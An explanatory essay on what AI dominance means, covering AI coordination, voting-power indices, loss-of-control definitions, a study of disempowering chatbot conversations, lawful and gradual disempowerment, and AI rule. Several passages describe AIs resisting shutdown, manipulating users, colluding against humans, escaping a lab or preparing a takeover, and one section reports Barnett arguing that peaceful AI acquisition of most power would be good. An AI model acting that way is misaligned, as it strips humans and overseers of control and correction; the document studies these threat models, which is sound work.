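This is an argument against a decisive strategic advantage, not against AI dominance in general. If a thousand AI systems each held 0.09% of the world's power, none could take over alone, but together they would hold 90%. AI could easily hold most of the power in the lawful future that Barnett describes.

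The argument also depends on what is being compared. Humans as a species have far more power than any other species. Chimpanzees gained little from the division of humans into rival tribes and nations, because none of the rivals was fighting for the chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky argues that competition between AIs would not protect humans. He imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals living alongside humanity. Humans couldn't reliably work out what a superintelligence's code would do, so they couldn't take part in the agreements the systems made with each other. He thinks the 20 would naturally cooperate among themselves and leave humanity out. Hanson quotes this passage in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* and finds it quite implausible that all advanced AIs would join together to defeat the checks that competition provides.

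There are reasons to expect AI systems to cooperate well. In the online discussion *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, one participant argues that sufficiently intelligent systems would see that coordinating helped them achieve more of their goals, and would be clever enough to overcome the obstacles. If AI developed very quickly, many of the systems might also be copies or close variants of one another.

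However, systems with different owners would have no obvious way to inspect each other's code, though each owner could inspect its own system. An AI that proposed a conspiracy would risk being reported by another AI, just as people who plot against a dictator risk being reported. Copies of the same AI might not be natural allies either, since two copies that each wanted resources for themselves would have competing goals.

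Barnett adds that AI systems' ability to coordinate will probably improve gradually, so people would see them forming larger alliances and could act before any alliance was strong enough to take over. This part of his case is weaker, because people often fail to act on dangers they have noticed, as they did for decades with climate change. AI systems might also be able to take over without perfect unity. The Spanish conquerors of Mexico fought one another during the conquest and still won, with the help of local allies who greatly outnumbered them.

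How many rivals survive also depends on how much is lost in conquest. People often gain more from trade than from force, partly because, as Hoffman notes, enslaving someone destroys a lot of value. This may not hold among AIs. A system far stronger than each of its rivals could defeat them one at a time, then run copies of itself on their computers.

Weaker systems could respond by making their hardware useless to anyone who captured it, or by agreeing to punish any attacker together. They could also negotiate a surrender. In Hoffman's example, the weaker of two systems holds 30% of their combined resources. The stronger system could change its goals so that it would spend up to 30% of those resources on what the weaker one wanted. After enough such deals, a world of many AIs could become a singleton without any fighting. Humans would have a place in the final agreement only if they had something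 to bargain with or some of the systems cared about them.

### Votes and voting power

A share of resources is not the same as a share of power, though Carlsmith's phrase "most of the power or resources" could suggest that the two go together. The difference is easiest to see in an assembly, where everyone knows exactly how many votes each member has.

Suppose an assembly has 100 votes and needs 51 to pass a law. One human party has 50 votes, a bloc of AI systems has 49, and a small human party has 1. *Power in Weighted Voting Systems* (Brodie, 2011) calls these numbers a famous example, though its version does not involve AI. The Banzhaf index measures a party's power by counting the winning coalitions to which it is critical, meaning those that would not have enough votes without it.

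| Winning coalition | Total votes | Critical parties |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 and the 49 | 99 | Both |
| The 50 and the 1 | 51 | Both |
| All three | 100 | Only the 50 |

The large human party is critical three times, and the AI bloc and the small party once each, for a total of five. Their shares of the power are therefore 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The AI bloc has 49 times as many votes as the small party but the same power, because either one can only give the large party the extra votes it needs.

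The Shapley–Shubik index instead has the parties join a coalition one at a time and counts how often each is pivotal, meaning that its votes bring the total to 51 or more. The three parties can join in six orders. The large party is pivotal in four of them and each of the others in one, so the shares of power are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The AI bloc still has no more power than the party with a single vote.

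Moving a few votes can greatly change the AI bloc's power. If one vote moves from the large human party to the bloc, the two exchange positions, and the bloc's Banzhaf power rises from 1/5 to 3/5. One more vote gives it 51 and all the power. The number of votes needed to pass a law also affects power. If the bloc keeps its original 49 votes but the assembly requires 67 to pass a law, the single vote has no power, and the two large groups have half each.

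Seat counts and voting power also differ in real parliaments. Moravian University's *Calculating Power* works out the index for the Scottish Parliament at a time when the Liberal Democrats had 14 more seats than the Scottish Green Party. Both parties had 3/27 of the voting power. The Conservatives had 5/27 with only one more seat than the Liberal Democrats.

The index also shows that the power of AI systems depends on whether they act together. Suppose a human party has 40 votes and three AI systems have 20 each, with 51 still needed to win. The human party is critical to six winning coalitions and each AI system to two, so the humans have half of the power and each AI system has a sixth. The AI systems hold 60% of the votes, but their shares of power add up to only half. If they merge into one bloc, they have all of the power. Barnett and Yudkowsky disagree about how likely such a merger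 is, so they could disagree about who is in charge of the same assembly.

The Banzhaf index treats every coalition as equally likely, which is often unrealistic. If the two human parties in the first assembly always voted together, the AI bloc would never affect the result, even with 49% of the votes. The index also leaves out everything that happens before the vote. An AI system with no votes could have a great deal of real authority if it drafted the bills and nobody else understood them.

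The gap between resources and power also exists outside parliaments, where it is harder to calculate. A company that owns a city's only power station may hold 2% of the city's wealth but be able to shut down the rest of its economy. The example of an invented society in which trained software held 40% of the power depends on the assumption that power can be measured. Counting the software's money, computers or votes would not have produced that figure.

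### How long the power lasts

Power can also be great but brief. A general who controls the capital for a weekend may have nearly all the power in the country during that time, but historians would call this a failed coup rather than dominance.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, separate size from duration. They work at Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, and their subject is events in which humans lose control of AI systems. By severity they mean how many people an event affects and how badly. By persistence they mean how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on these two axes and divided the possibilities into three categories:

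- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. It falls below the economic threshold that US agencies use to identify national-level events.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The axes are useful for thinking about power, but the scenarios' positions on them are not. Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a proxy, on arbitrary scales from 0 to 100, and left out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. If humanity permanently handed all important decisions to AI and became much richer as a result, a measure based on economic damage could miss the event entirely.

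Official definitions disagree about whether a loss of control must be permanent. The International AI Safety Report describes it as having no clear path back, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't require the loss to be irreversible. An incident that engineers reversed after a month could therefore count under the code's definition but not the report's.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a much higher standard for permanent human disempowerment. Humanity must lose meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. Dependence on AI, temporary delegation and a limited interruption of control are not enough. A country that let AI set its budget for fifty years would not qualify if its parliament could still take back control of it.

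They use separate quantities for the present and the future. H is the amount of meaningful influence humans have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. Q is the probability that humans avoid a permanent loss of influence, given that some hazardous process F is under way:

Q = P(no permanent loss of influence | F)

The probability of permanent loss is therefore 1 − Q. Suppose humans have very little influence in two societies, with H at 0.1 in both. In one, people still know how to run the institutions and could replace the AI systems, so Q is 0.9. In the other, nobody remembers how to run them, and Q is 0.05. AI is equally dominant in both today, but the chance that humans never recover their influence is 10% in the first society and 95% in the second. These numbers are illustrative, since Sienicki and Sienicki say that H has no calibrated scale.

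Neither a low value of Q nor a failure to recover by a particular date shows that the loss is already permanent. Humans could regain control after a century of AI rule, or after ten centuries. People living under AI therefore couldn't establish by observation alone that its power would last forever. They would need an argument for why humans had no remaining way to regain control.

This is a good reason not to include permanence in the definition of AI dominance. Otherwise, people who took orders from machines all their lives might never be able to say whether AI dominated them. The stricter definition of a decisive strategic advantage in *Demonstrating Restraint* does require the holder to be able to keep its position indefinitely. Hoffman assumes that singletons are always stable, but Bostrom says only that one might be perpetually stable, for example if surveillance and mind control became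 good enough to prevent any internal challenge.

### Measured disempowerment in conversations with AI

No one has measured how much power AI holds in a whole society, but researchers have measured situational disempowerment in individual conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. In the paper's terms, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

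One of their examples is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland when it contains endangered species. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature when those aren't her values. Or she might understand the facts and care about the forest, but the public comment she asks the assistant to draft might not express her position.

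Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did afterwards. They compare this potential to a doctor's position. A doctor controls a patient's access to drugs and much of what the patient understands about their own health, and so could disempower the patient but may well not.

To protect privacy, AI models did most of the reading. A small model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. Severe reality distortion potential, for instance, includes confirming a user's delusions, and severe action distortion potential means the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings.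 This is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels, since a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" would pass.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

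The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, and found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases in which someone's value judgments had demonstrably become inauthentic. They consider these figures a likely lower bound, because many people would never come back to tell Claude that they regretted something.

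Even low rates can involve many people. If an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations a day with severe reality distortion potential. The problem may also have grown. In more than 500,000 conversations that users rated, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This could reflect changes in the models, in how people use them, or in who leaves ratings. Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than average, which suggests that many of them didn't mind.

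The study is good evidence that an assistant can mislead people or take over their decisions, and that this was uncommon in one company's product during one week. Rates may be very different for other assistants and newer models.

### Why effects on individual users don't add up

We can't add up these conversations to find out how much power AI has over society, mainly because situational disempowerment isn't a loss of power in any of the usual senses. Sharma and colleagues say that a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. Suppose AI systems ruled the world and told everyone the truth about it, and people lived by their own values within the few choices left to them. The rate of situational disempowerment could be zero even though AI held nearly all the power.

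The rate could also be high when AI held almost no power. If a chatbot persuaded a million people to each believe a different conspiracy theory, they would be worse off, but neither the chatbot nor anyone else would control what they did next.

Even when AI changes what people do, the effect on society depends on the direction of the changes as well as the number of people affected. Suppose an assistant misleads 1% of the voters in an electorate of 10 million, or 100,000 people. If it pushes half of them towards each candidate, the effects cancel out. If it moves all of them from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 200,000 votes, or two percentage points, which is enough to decide a close election but not a landslide.

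Much of the power in a society also lies outside conversations with chatbots. A woman might get excellent advice from Claude every evening and still lose her job to an AI system, along with the bargaining power that her labour gave her. Sharma and colleagues analysed conversations separately and did not follow people over time, so their data could not show such a loss.

They suggest how what they measured could lead to the gradual disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues, which they accept would be more permanent, structural and pervasive. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less faithfully, they could displace people who work alone, and more of the economy would then become less aligned with what people want. To find out whether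 this is happening, researchers would need to know which teams win business and whether those teams' work reflects their members' values.

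## Power taken by force, acquired lawfully, or gained by degrees

AI systems could gain nine tenths of the power in a society by defeating its army. They could also earn it over a century by working, saving and winning elections. Or they could gain it gradually, as people handed over one task after another and became unable to do without them. Each route could lead to the same share of power, but people disagree about which would be a takeover and whether the lawful ones would be bad.

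### A takeover in which nobody breaks the law

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, Carlsmith (2024) counted avoiding "a bad form of AI takeover" as part of solving the alignment problem. Matthew Barnett replied that "alignment", "takeover" and "disempowered" could mean dramatically different things to different people, and he applied the terms to a scenario.

In Barnett's scenario, humans give AIs legal rights, and the AIs join human society. They gradually and lawfully acquire the vast majority of the wealth, political power and social status. The AIs are sentient and extremely competent, and most of them have alien goals. Most humans regard them as people. The law treats them as equals, so they can hold office and write new laws, and nobody owns them. Humans thrive. Many upload themselves to computers, expand their minds and stop calling themselves human.

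Barnett asked four questions about this world. Had an AI takeover occurred, and if so, was it bad? Were the AIs aligned? Were the humans disempowered? Was the outcome good or bad for humanity?

Carlsmith said he needed to know two more things. One was how much power the uploaded humans ended up with, since he doesn't count emulations as AI. If other AIs held most of the power, which seemed to be what Barnett had in mind, Carlsmith would call the humans disempowered and the outcome a takeover, even if the humans kept a little power and had wonderful lives.

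He also needed to know whether the AIs' alien goals, once achieved, would produce a future he would consider very low in value. He defines a takeover as bad if the AIs' methods strongly violate current human cooperative norms, as violence and law-breaking do, or if the resulting future has very little value. Barnett's AIs had broken no laws, so whether their takeover was bad depended on the future they made.

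Carlsmith suggested calling a takeover "uncooperative" if the AIs use unacceptable methods and "bad-future" if the future turns out nearly worthless. If AIs overthrew every government and then ran a world that people loved, their takeover would be uncooperative but not bad-future. The reverse would be true if they bought the solar system honestly and filled it with something pointless. Carlsmith wanted to avoid both kinds and thought it reasonable to group them, but he said he was leaning towards focusing on the uncooperative kind because of Barnett's questions.

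People can judge how an AI gains power as it happens. For example, a court can find that an AI bought a company lawfully. But nobody can judge the value of the whole future until much of it has taken place, and even then people with different values will judge it differently. Carlsmith's answer about alignment has the same difficulty. He said that law-abiding AIs would count as misaligned if the future they made turned out nearly worthless, and as aligned if it turned out well. Two groups of AIs could therefore treat humans identically for a century, and only one of them would be misaligned. Carlsmith saw a case for calling AIs misaligned only if they seek power uncooperatively, which would avoid this problem.

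The word "current" in Barnett's test of methods also matters, because the AIs he describes can write laws. Suppose they legalise the seizure of human property in 2090 and carry it out in 2091. They would have broken no law, but the takeover could still count as uncooperative because it violated norms that people hold today. If the test used the norms in force at the time, any group that controlled a parliament could make its methods acceptable by passing a law.

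### From "takeover" to "loss of control"

About six months later, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith (2025) said he now preferred "loss of control" to "takeover", because he thought "takeover" suggested too strongly a single, coordinated effort. Many AIs with different aims might escape human control separately and together hold all the power, while still fighting and trading with one another. He also liked that "loss of control" draws attention to the humans who lose power.

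The new term also covers different cases. Carlsmith says that an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown, manipulating people or acquiring unauthorised resources. He defines a loss of control as a situation in which rogue AIs have become the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. Voluntary transfers of power don't count, provided nobody manipulated or coerced the humans who made them. An AI can also be neither rogue nor under human control, and Carlsmith gives law-abiding AI citizens as an example.

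Barnett's world is therefore a takeover by the definition Carlsmith gave in 2024, but it is not a loss of control unless the AIs cheated. Carlsmith accepts that a voluntary transfer can still turn out badly, but he thinks people who work on alignment have worried too much about preventing that. In his view, they have often confused two problems: how to stop AIs from seeking power in unintended ways, and how to make sure the results are good if AIs have power without having sought it in those ways.

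Some very harmful cases also fall outside the definition. If a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world and the AI does so, it has done what its designers intended and hasn't gone rogue. If a dictator tells an AI general to conquer a neighbouring country, the general isn't rogue unless it ignores his instructions or refuses to return control of the army.

AIs could also acquire some of their power lawfully and the rest by force. Carlsmith describes a spectrum of how much power rogue AIs seize and how much they already have. He first saw this spectrum in work by Ben Chang. At one extreme, an AI escapes from a secure laboratory where it was only undergoing safety tests, then takes over. At the other, AIs go rogue after humans have put them in charge of companies, courts and armies, and perhaps given them legal rights.

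A lawful transfer could be the first stage of a seizure. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AIs property rights so that a violent takeover would no longer be worthwhile for them, but acknowledges that an AI might use its legal protection to prepare a takeover quietly. The proposal relies on rival AIs to help stop this, which assumes that they wouldn't cooperate against humans, and that assumption is disputed.

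### Barnett's defence of peaceful disempowerment

By 2025 Barnett was distinguishing violent from peaceful human disempowerment. In the violent kind, AIs take power by force, which he considers morally bad but unlikely. In the peaceful kind, humans willingly transfer power through legal and economic processes. He thinks this would probably be good, or at least morally neutral, and hopes he is working towards it.

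Barnett has defended this view with a thought experiment in which robots lawfully come to own most of the world's wealth. The robots are made of silicon and look like robots, but they behave and feel happiness and pain exactly as humans do. Barnett says we would have no intrinsic reason to mind the robots growing rich more than a group of humans growing rich. Anyone who fears a peaceful takeover by other AIs should therefore be able to name a morally relevant difference between those AIs and the robots.

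Barnett finds neither of two possible differences between robots identical to us and other AIs compelling: that the robots would never kill us, and that they would be sure to share our values. Humans have committed genocide against other humans, so the robots might do the same. They also might not share our values, because humans disagree with one another a great deal, and the United States and China as groups have different values.

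The argument shows that being made of silicon is not by itself a reason to object. It works less well as a defence of the scenario he put to Carlsmith, in which most of the AIs have alien goals, because disagreement among humans doesn't show that alien goals would be no worse. If the robots are functionally identical to humans, they also presumably can't copy themselves in an afternoon, as software could. This difference matters for elections, because a population of programs that doubled every day could lawfully win any election decided by a simple count of voters.

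One participant in the discussion agreed that we should let such robots, and various other AIs, grow rich lawfully, but thought that this left out our responsibilities as their creators. He compared us to people who have a large nursery of babies and hear from an oracle that the babies will be extremely influential, and who should therefore take more care than usual in raising them. This is a good reason to be careful about which AIs we create, and Barnett could accept it without changing his view of how to treat them afterwards.

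The more serious objection is that lawful transfers could leave people with nothing to eat. A critic asked Barnett about AIs that buy farmland and use it for something else, so that over months or years many people can't provide for themselves, even though nobody has committed a crime. Another feared that AIs would compete fairly, outdo humans at nearly all economic work, and end up owning everything, including the rights to all water.

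Barnett agreed that it would be bad if a large fraction of humanity became destitute and died, but said it would be just as bad if humans caused it. He thought this outcome unlikely, because automation would create so much wealth that meeting everyone's material needs would be easy. People could live on dividends, interest, the sale of assets, welfare payments, charity and help from relatives, or do jobs such as childcare, where customers might prefer a human. The critic replied that if more than 90% of people needed welfare or charity to survive, humans would have lost their bargaining power.

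Barnett's answer establishes that somebody could afford to feed everyone, but not that anybody would. In his original scenario, the AIs hold most of the political power, so they would largely decide how generous welfare was. People with enough shares might be safe as long as the AIs respected their property. Everyone else would depend on the AIs' goodwill, or on laws that the AIs could change.

### Losing influence without a struggle

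Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humans could lose power even if AIs have no legal rights and no plan to gain power. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't work without people. They suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that we hardly notice it because we have never seen a society that didn't depend on people.

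People can buy what they want mainly because somebody pays them to work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and around 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. If AI does the work, money will by default stop flowing to workers, who will then have less influence over what firms produce. Employers may not want this. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* gives the example of a hammer manufacturer who has known his workers' families for years. When a competitor buys robots that make hammers more cheaply, the manufacturer has to buy them too or shut down.

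Culture has also depended on people. A harmful ideology could do only so much damage, because communities that adopted it tended to fail and it then lost its followers. Once AIs produce, spread and consume much of the culture, an idea can survive without benefiting any human.

Kulveit and colleagues give the small early example of Sydney, an emotionally volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then take on a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm. It spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

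States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit told CBS News that countries whose economies and armies ran on AI might come to resemble oil states, which tend to be authoritarian because they don't rely on most of their citizens for taxes. A ruler with an automated army could ignore protests, as in an AI-enabled coup, but nobody would have to plan this situation for it to arise.

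These systems can keep one another in check, as when the state regulates firms and voters correct the state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that they can just as easily make one another worse. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence public policy and public attitudes. Firms that profit from replacing people with AI could do the same, and the resulting policies would increase their profits further.

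Attempts to fix the problem can also move it elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, nobody starves, but the government no longer needs its citizens' taxes, and they rely on it for their income.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their basic needs or protect their basic freedoms. Suppose humans own everything at first, and their wealth grows by 5% a year while total wealth grows by 10%, because AI systems keep the rest of the growth. After 50 years, humans are about 11 times richer but own only about 10% of the total. They are relatively disempowered, though many of them are probably very happy with the result.

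But the supply of land is nearly fixed. If land prices rise as fast as total wealth, they will be about 117 times as high after 50 years, and humans with 11 times as much money will be able to afford only a tenth of the land they once owned. If food production still needs land, relative disempowerment can then become absolute, even though nobody has less money than before.

Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work and share it more widely, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Absolute disempowerment would mean that people no longer understood or benefited from most culture, or that AI systems used culture to manipulate people.

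A relatively disempowered electorate might still vote and enjoy low crime and efficient public services, but have little effect on what the government did. If the disempowerment were absolute, the state might treat people as a security risk and enforce laws that none of them could understand.

### Whether owning the capital would be enough

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose their wages and still have an income, because humans own the capital. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital. If AIs do earn wages, competition may push their pay down to the cost of running them, since anyone can create another AI worker by paying for more computing power. The AIs would then have nothing left to save. If they somehow earned much more, governments could tax over half of it and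 give the money to humans.

Davidson accepts that this would concentrate economic power, but in the hands of a few humans rather than AI systems. He also finds it hard to see how the leaders of the main countries and AI companies would lose power if their AI systems were aligned. There are few such leaders, truthful AI advisers could warn them of what was coming, and they would have strong reasons to cooperate. He guesses that all humans losing power despite a solution to technical alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

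Defenders of *Gradual Disempowerment* cite the history of capital ownership. When the Industrial Revolution began, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. As *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* points out, they lost their dominance within one or two centuries, often without violence. Land had been the main form of capital, but factories and railways now brought the best returns, and much of the growth went to newcomers. Spreading investments across the whole economy wouldn't necessarily have saved the aristocrats, because it is very hard to buy a share of every new firm, and even today nobody can invest in all technology startups. This is one way human wealth could grow at 5% a year while total wealth grew at 10%.

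One reader objected that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average, and others replied that few such families remain. A better objection was that aristocrats had to rely on industrialists and workers who had their own interests. If aligned AIs did all the work, people who owned a given share of the capital would also own that share of the AI industrialists and workers, all devoted to making them richer. The comparison with the aristocracy is therefore strongest if AIs are misaligned, which supports Davidson's view that gradual disempowerment mostly depends on misalignment or else leaves some humans in power.

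Kulveit answered Davidson that property rights depend on a state that enforces them, so people who live on investments need the state to keep protecting their property. Davidson objected that wages depend on the state as well. Another defender of the paper replied that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) raises the more drastic possibility that sufficiently capable AI disregards human property rights, perhaps after a conflict over energy, land or minerals.

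Davidson also questioned whether handing decisions to AI is bad. Humans can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI might be better in all these respects. It might even give us more effective control over our situation. Sharma and colleagues similarly say that deferring to AI isn't a problem in itself.

Kulveit replied that Davidson needs to specify whom the AI is aligned to. If a government's systems follow the president, the republic has become a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. If they follow the state as an institution, no particular person commands them. Ministers would approve what the systems proposed, and the human principals (people whose wishes the systems are supposed to carry out) might have no real power.

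He compared this with HM Revenue and Customs, Britain's tax authority, which collects money in the name of the king. Centuries ago the monarch had much say over such revenue and could spend it, but the king now has almost no say. A billionaire's AI-run companies could likewise earn money in her name while she had little influence over how they earned or spent it.

Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals. He also asked why AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people, which bears on whether such a government would be good to live under. Kulveit's answer concerns who would control it. The AI might well pursue those aims, but that wouldn't give the people any power. It could protect everyone for centuries under instructions that nobody could change.

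The question about officials is harder for Kulveit. One of his allies in the discussion suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and then their AI takes over what they own. If enough leaders took such deals, the others would need short-term power to keep up. This is possible, but only if many powerful people care very little about what happens after a hundred years.

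Davidson himself tried to build the strongest version of the case by imagining about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs. In his scenario, people can compete only by using AIs that give them a tiny benefit and divert over 99% of the value to the AIs' own aims. People gradually adopt ideologies that justify this, and stop wanting AI that tells them the truth about it. He found the story more convincing than he had expected, but the AIs in it are misaligned. He could also tell a coherent version with aligned AIs, but didn't think it was a major threat.

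### Consent, legality, reversal and timing

| | Seizure by force | Lawful acquisition | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | None, or only under threat | People may agree to AI rights and to each sale | People may agree to each step without ever choosing the result |
| Legality | Illegal under existing law | Legal once AIs can own property and hold office | Mostly legal already |
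| Reversibility | Depends on whether humans can defeat the AIs | Humans can repeal AI rights while they control the legislature | Humans can take tasks back while they have the skills and authority to do so |
| When dominance begins | Often on a fairly clear date | When the AIs' share of power passes a threshold | Probably on no clear date |

Both Barnett's "willingly" and Carlsmith's "voluntary" leave open whose consent matters. If a parliament votes by 55 to 45 to let AIs own property, nearly half its members have refused consent, and people not yet born have had no say. We accept this for ordinary laws, partly because a later parliament can repeal them.

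Individual consent doesn't settle the matter either. A reader of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* observed that many individual aristocrats gained from industrial reforms that weakened their class. Similarly, every farmer who sells a field to an AI might be happy with the price, even if all of them would have voted against selling every field.

People can also agree to give up power because they fear it will be taken by force. In the discussion of Davidson's critique, a reader objected to Kulveit's example of the monarchy because British kings didn't lose their power painlessly. Charles I was beheaded after trying to overrule Parliament, and James II was deposed. Later kings gave up their powers when Parliament asked, but they knew what had happened to Charles, James and Louis XVI of France. If AIs took over a few countries violently and the rest then surrendered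 by treaty, the later transfers would look lawful, but Carlsmith wouldn't count them as voluntary.

Barnett's route is not yet legally available. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) explains that current law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services, not as persons who can own assets. It also warns that the line between managing someone else's property and owning property can easily disappear in practice. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses companies that would act through AI but have human owners, and suggests that an owner might rationally let a successful AI spend some of the company's assets on the AI's own goals, as a kind of salary. An AI could then control wealth that legally belongs to the company.

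Gradual disempowerment needs even less legal change, since companies can already replace staff with software and ministers can already take advice from it. If AI agents later gain broad legal rights, they could also reduce human participation in making and applying the law, and make the legal system increasingly alien to humans, a risk that *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls "legal disempowerment".

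People disagree most about whether gradual disempowerment is reversible. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence they describe "effectively irreversible". Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they include only feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to notice, organise and fight back, so the process might branch, reverse or change abruptly. His historical examples make resistance plausible, but they can't show that it would succeed against a state with an automated police force.

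Davidson also thinks a slow process gives people time to understand the problem and respond, possibly with AI's help. But that time helps only while people can still act on what they learn. The permanent loss that Sienicki and Sienicki define could happen well before AI does every job, or it could never happen.

Power that AIs acquire lawfully becomes harder to take back as it grows. If AIs held 5% of the seats in parliament, humans could repeal AI rights by an ordinary vote, but at 60% humans would need the consent of some of the AIs or would have to break the law. Power seized by force isn't necessarily more permanent, since people have overthrown many rulers who gained power that way.

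The start of dominance is easiest to date when power is seized. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, says that if people lose control gradually, there may be no clear, dramatic moment when it happens, and the loss might feel like a relief. AI could decide matters without people, or effectively join the groups that decide. It could also control the agenda by choosing which options people see, and they wouldn't know what it had left out.

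Boudreaux suggests watching trends such as how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. These are sensible measures, but they are hard to interpret because people will also override advice less often if it gets better.

Suppose that in an invented country AI systems do most of the paid work from 2040, draft most of the laws from 2045 and own most of the wealth from 2070. Members of parliament lose the practical ability to overrule them in 2055, but don't find out until they try in 2062. AI dominance begins in 2070 if it means owning most of the wealth, but in 2055 if it means winning serious disagreements.

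## Democratic and autocratic rule by AI

AI systems that hold most of the power in a country, however they got it, might stand for election every four years and obey the courts, or they might issue orders that nobody can appeal. Vinding treats the level of power and the way it is exercised as two distinct but related dimensions. His two examples differ on both. In one, AI has most of the power in a democratically elected government. In the other, it has total power, limited only by physics.

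The two dimensions allow four combinations. The cases in this table are invented.

| | Democratic exercise | Autocratic exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Limited power | An AI prime minister whom voters elect for four years and whose orders the courts can strike down | A program that runs one island by decree, but would fall if the neighbouring states cut its undersea cables |
| Near-total power | A system that could do almost anything physically possible, and does what a yearly world referendum tells it to do | A system with the same abilities that consults nobody |

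The referendum case is less stable than it looks, because a system with near-total power could refuse the voters' order to shut down. The voters control it only as long as it is willing to obey, and a change in its goals would end the democracy without any change to the constitution. If the voters could force it to shut down, it would not have near-total power. A single ruler with that much power is therefore very hard to vote out. The problem is smaller when many AI systems share the power. For example, ten billion AI citizens could jointly control the solar system and still vote one another out of office every year.

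Limited autocracy may not last either because, as Forethought argued, an autocrat with a loyal AI workforce might no longer need human supporters. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) likewise warn in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that AI could make despots more totalitarian and harder to overthrow, which would reduce their need to accommodate the elite or the public.

Whether rule is democratic is also a separate question from whether humans or machines rule. Bales counts humans as shaping civilisation whether they do it through democratic consultation or one dictator's whims. If software deposed a dictator who ruled the whole world and took over his powers, humanity would be disenfranchised, but nearly everyone would already have had no say.

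### What would make AI rule democratic

To judge an AI government's claim to be democratic, we mostly need to know who may vote, whether voters can remove their rulers, and whether people can contest particular decisions.

A state in which only AI systems voted might be very democratic towards them and autocratic towards humans, as ancient Athens was towards its slaves. We need to know who can vote before we can say for whom the state is a democracy.

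Voters can replace a ruler only if they have an alternative. If every candidate runs on the same model, an election may change little more than the ruler's name. AI officials could also think much faster than voters. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) write in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds will probably be able to think at least thousands of times faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, a four-year term would feel like 4,000 years to the official serving it, giving it far more time than a human would have to plan for re-election.

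To contest a decision, people need someone independent who can understand and change it. If an AI system wrongly rejects a woman's pension claim, she gains little by appealing to another copy of that system, since the copy will probably make the same mistake.

Three arrangements could arguably pass these tests. In the most familiar, AI systems hold office and only humans vote. This is democratic if the voters can dismiss the officials in practice and someone else can do the work afterwards. But it may not be AI dominance, because the voters would win a serious disagreement.

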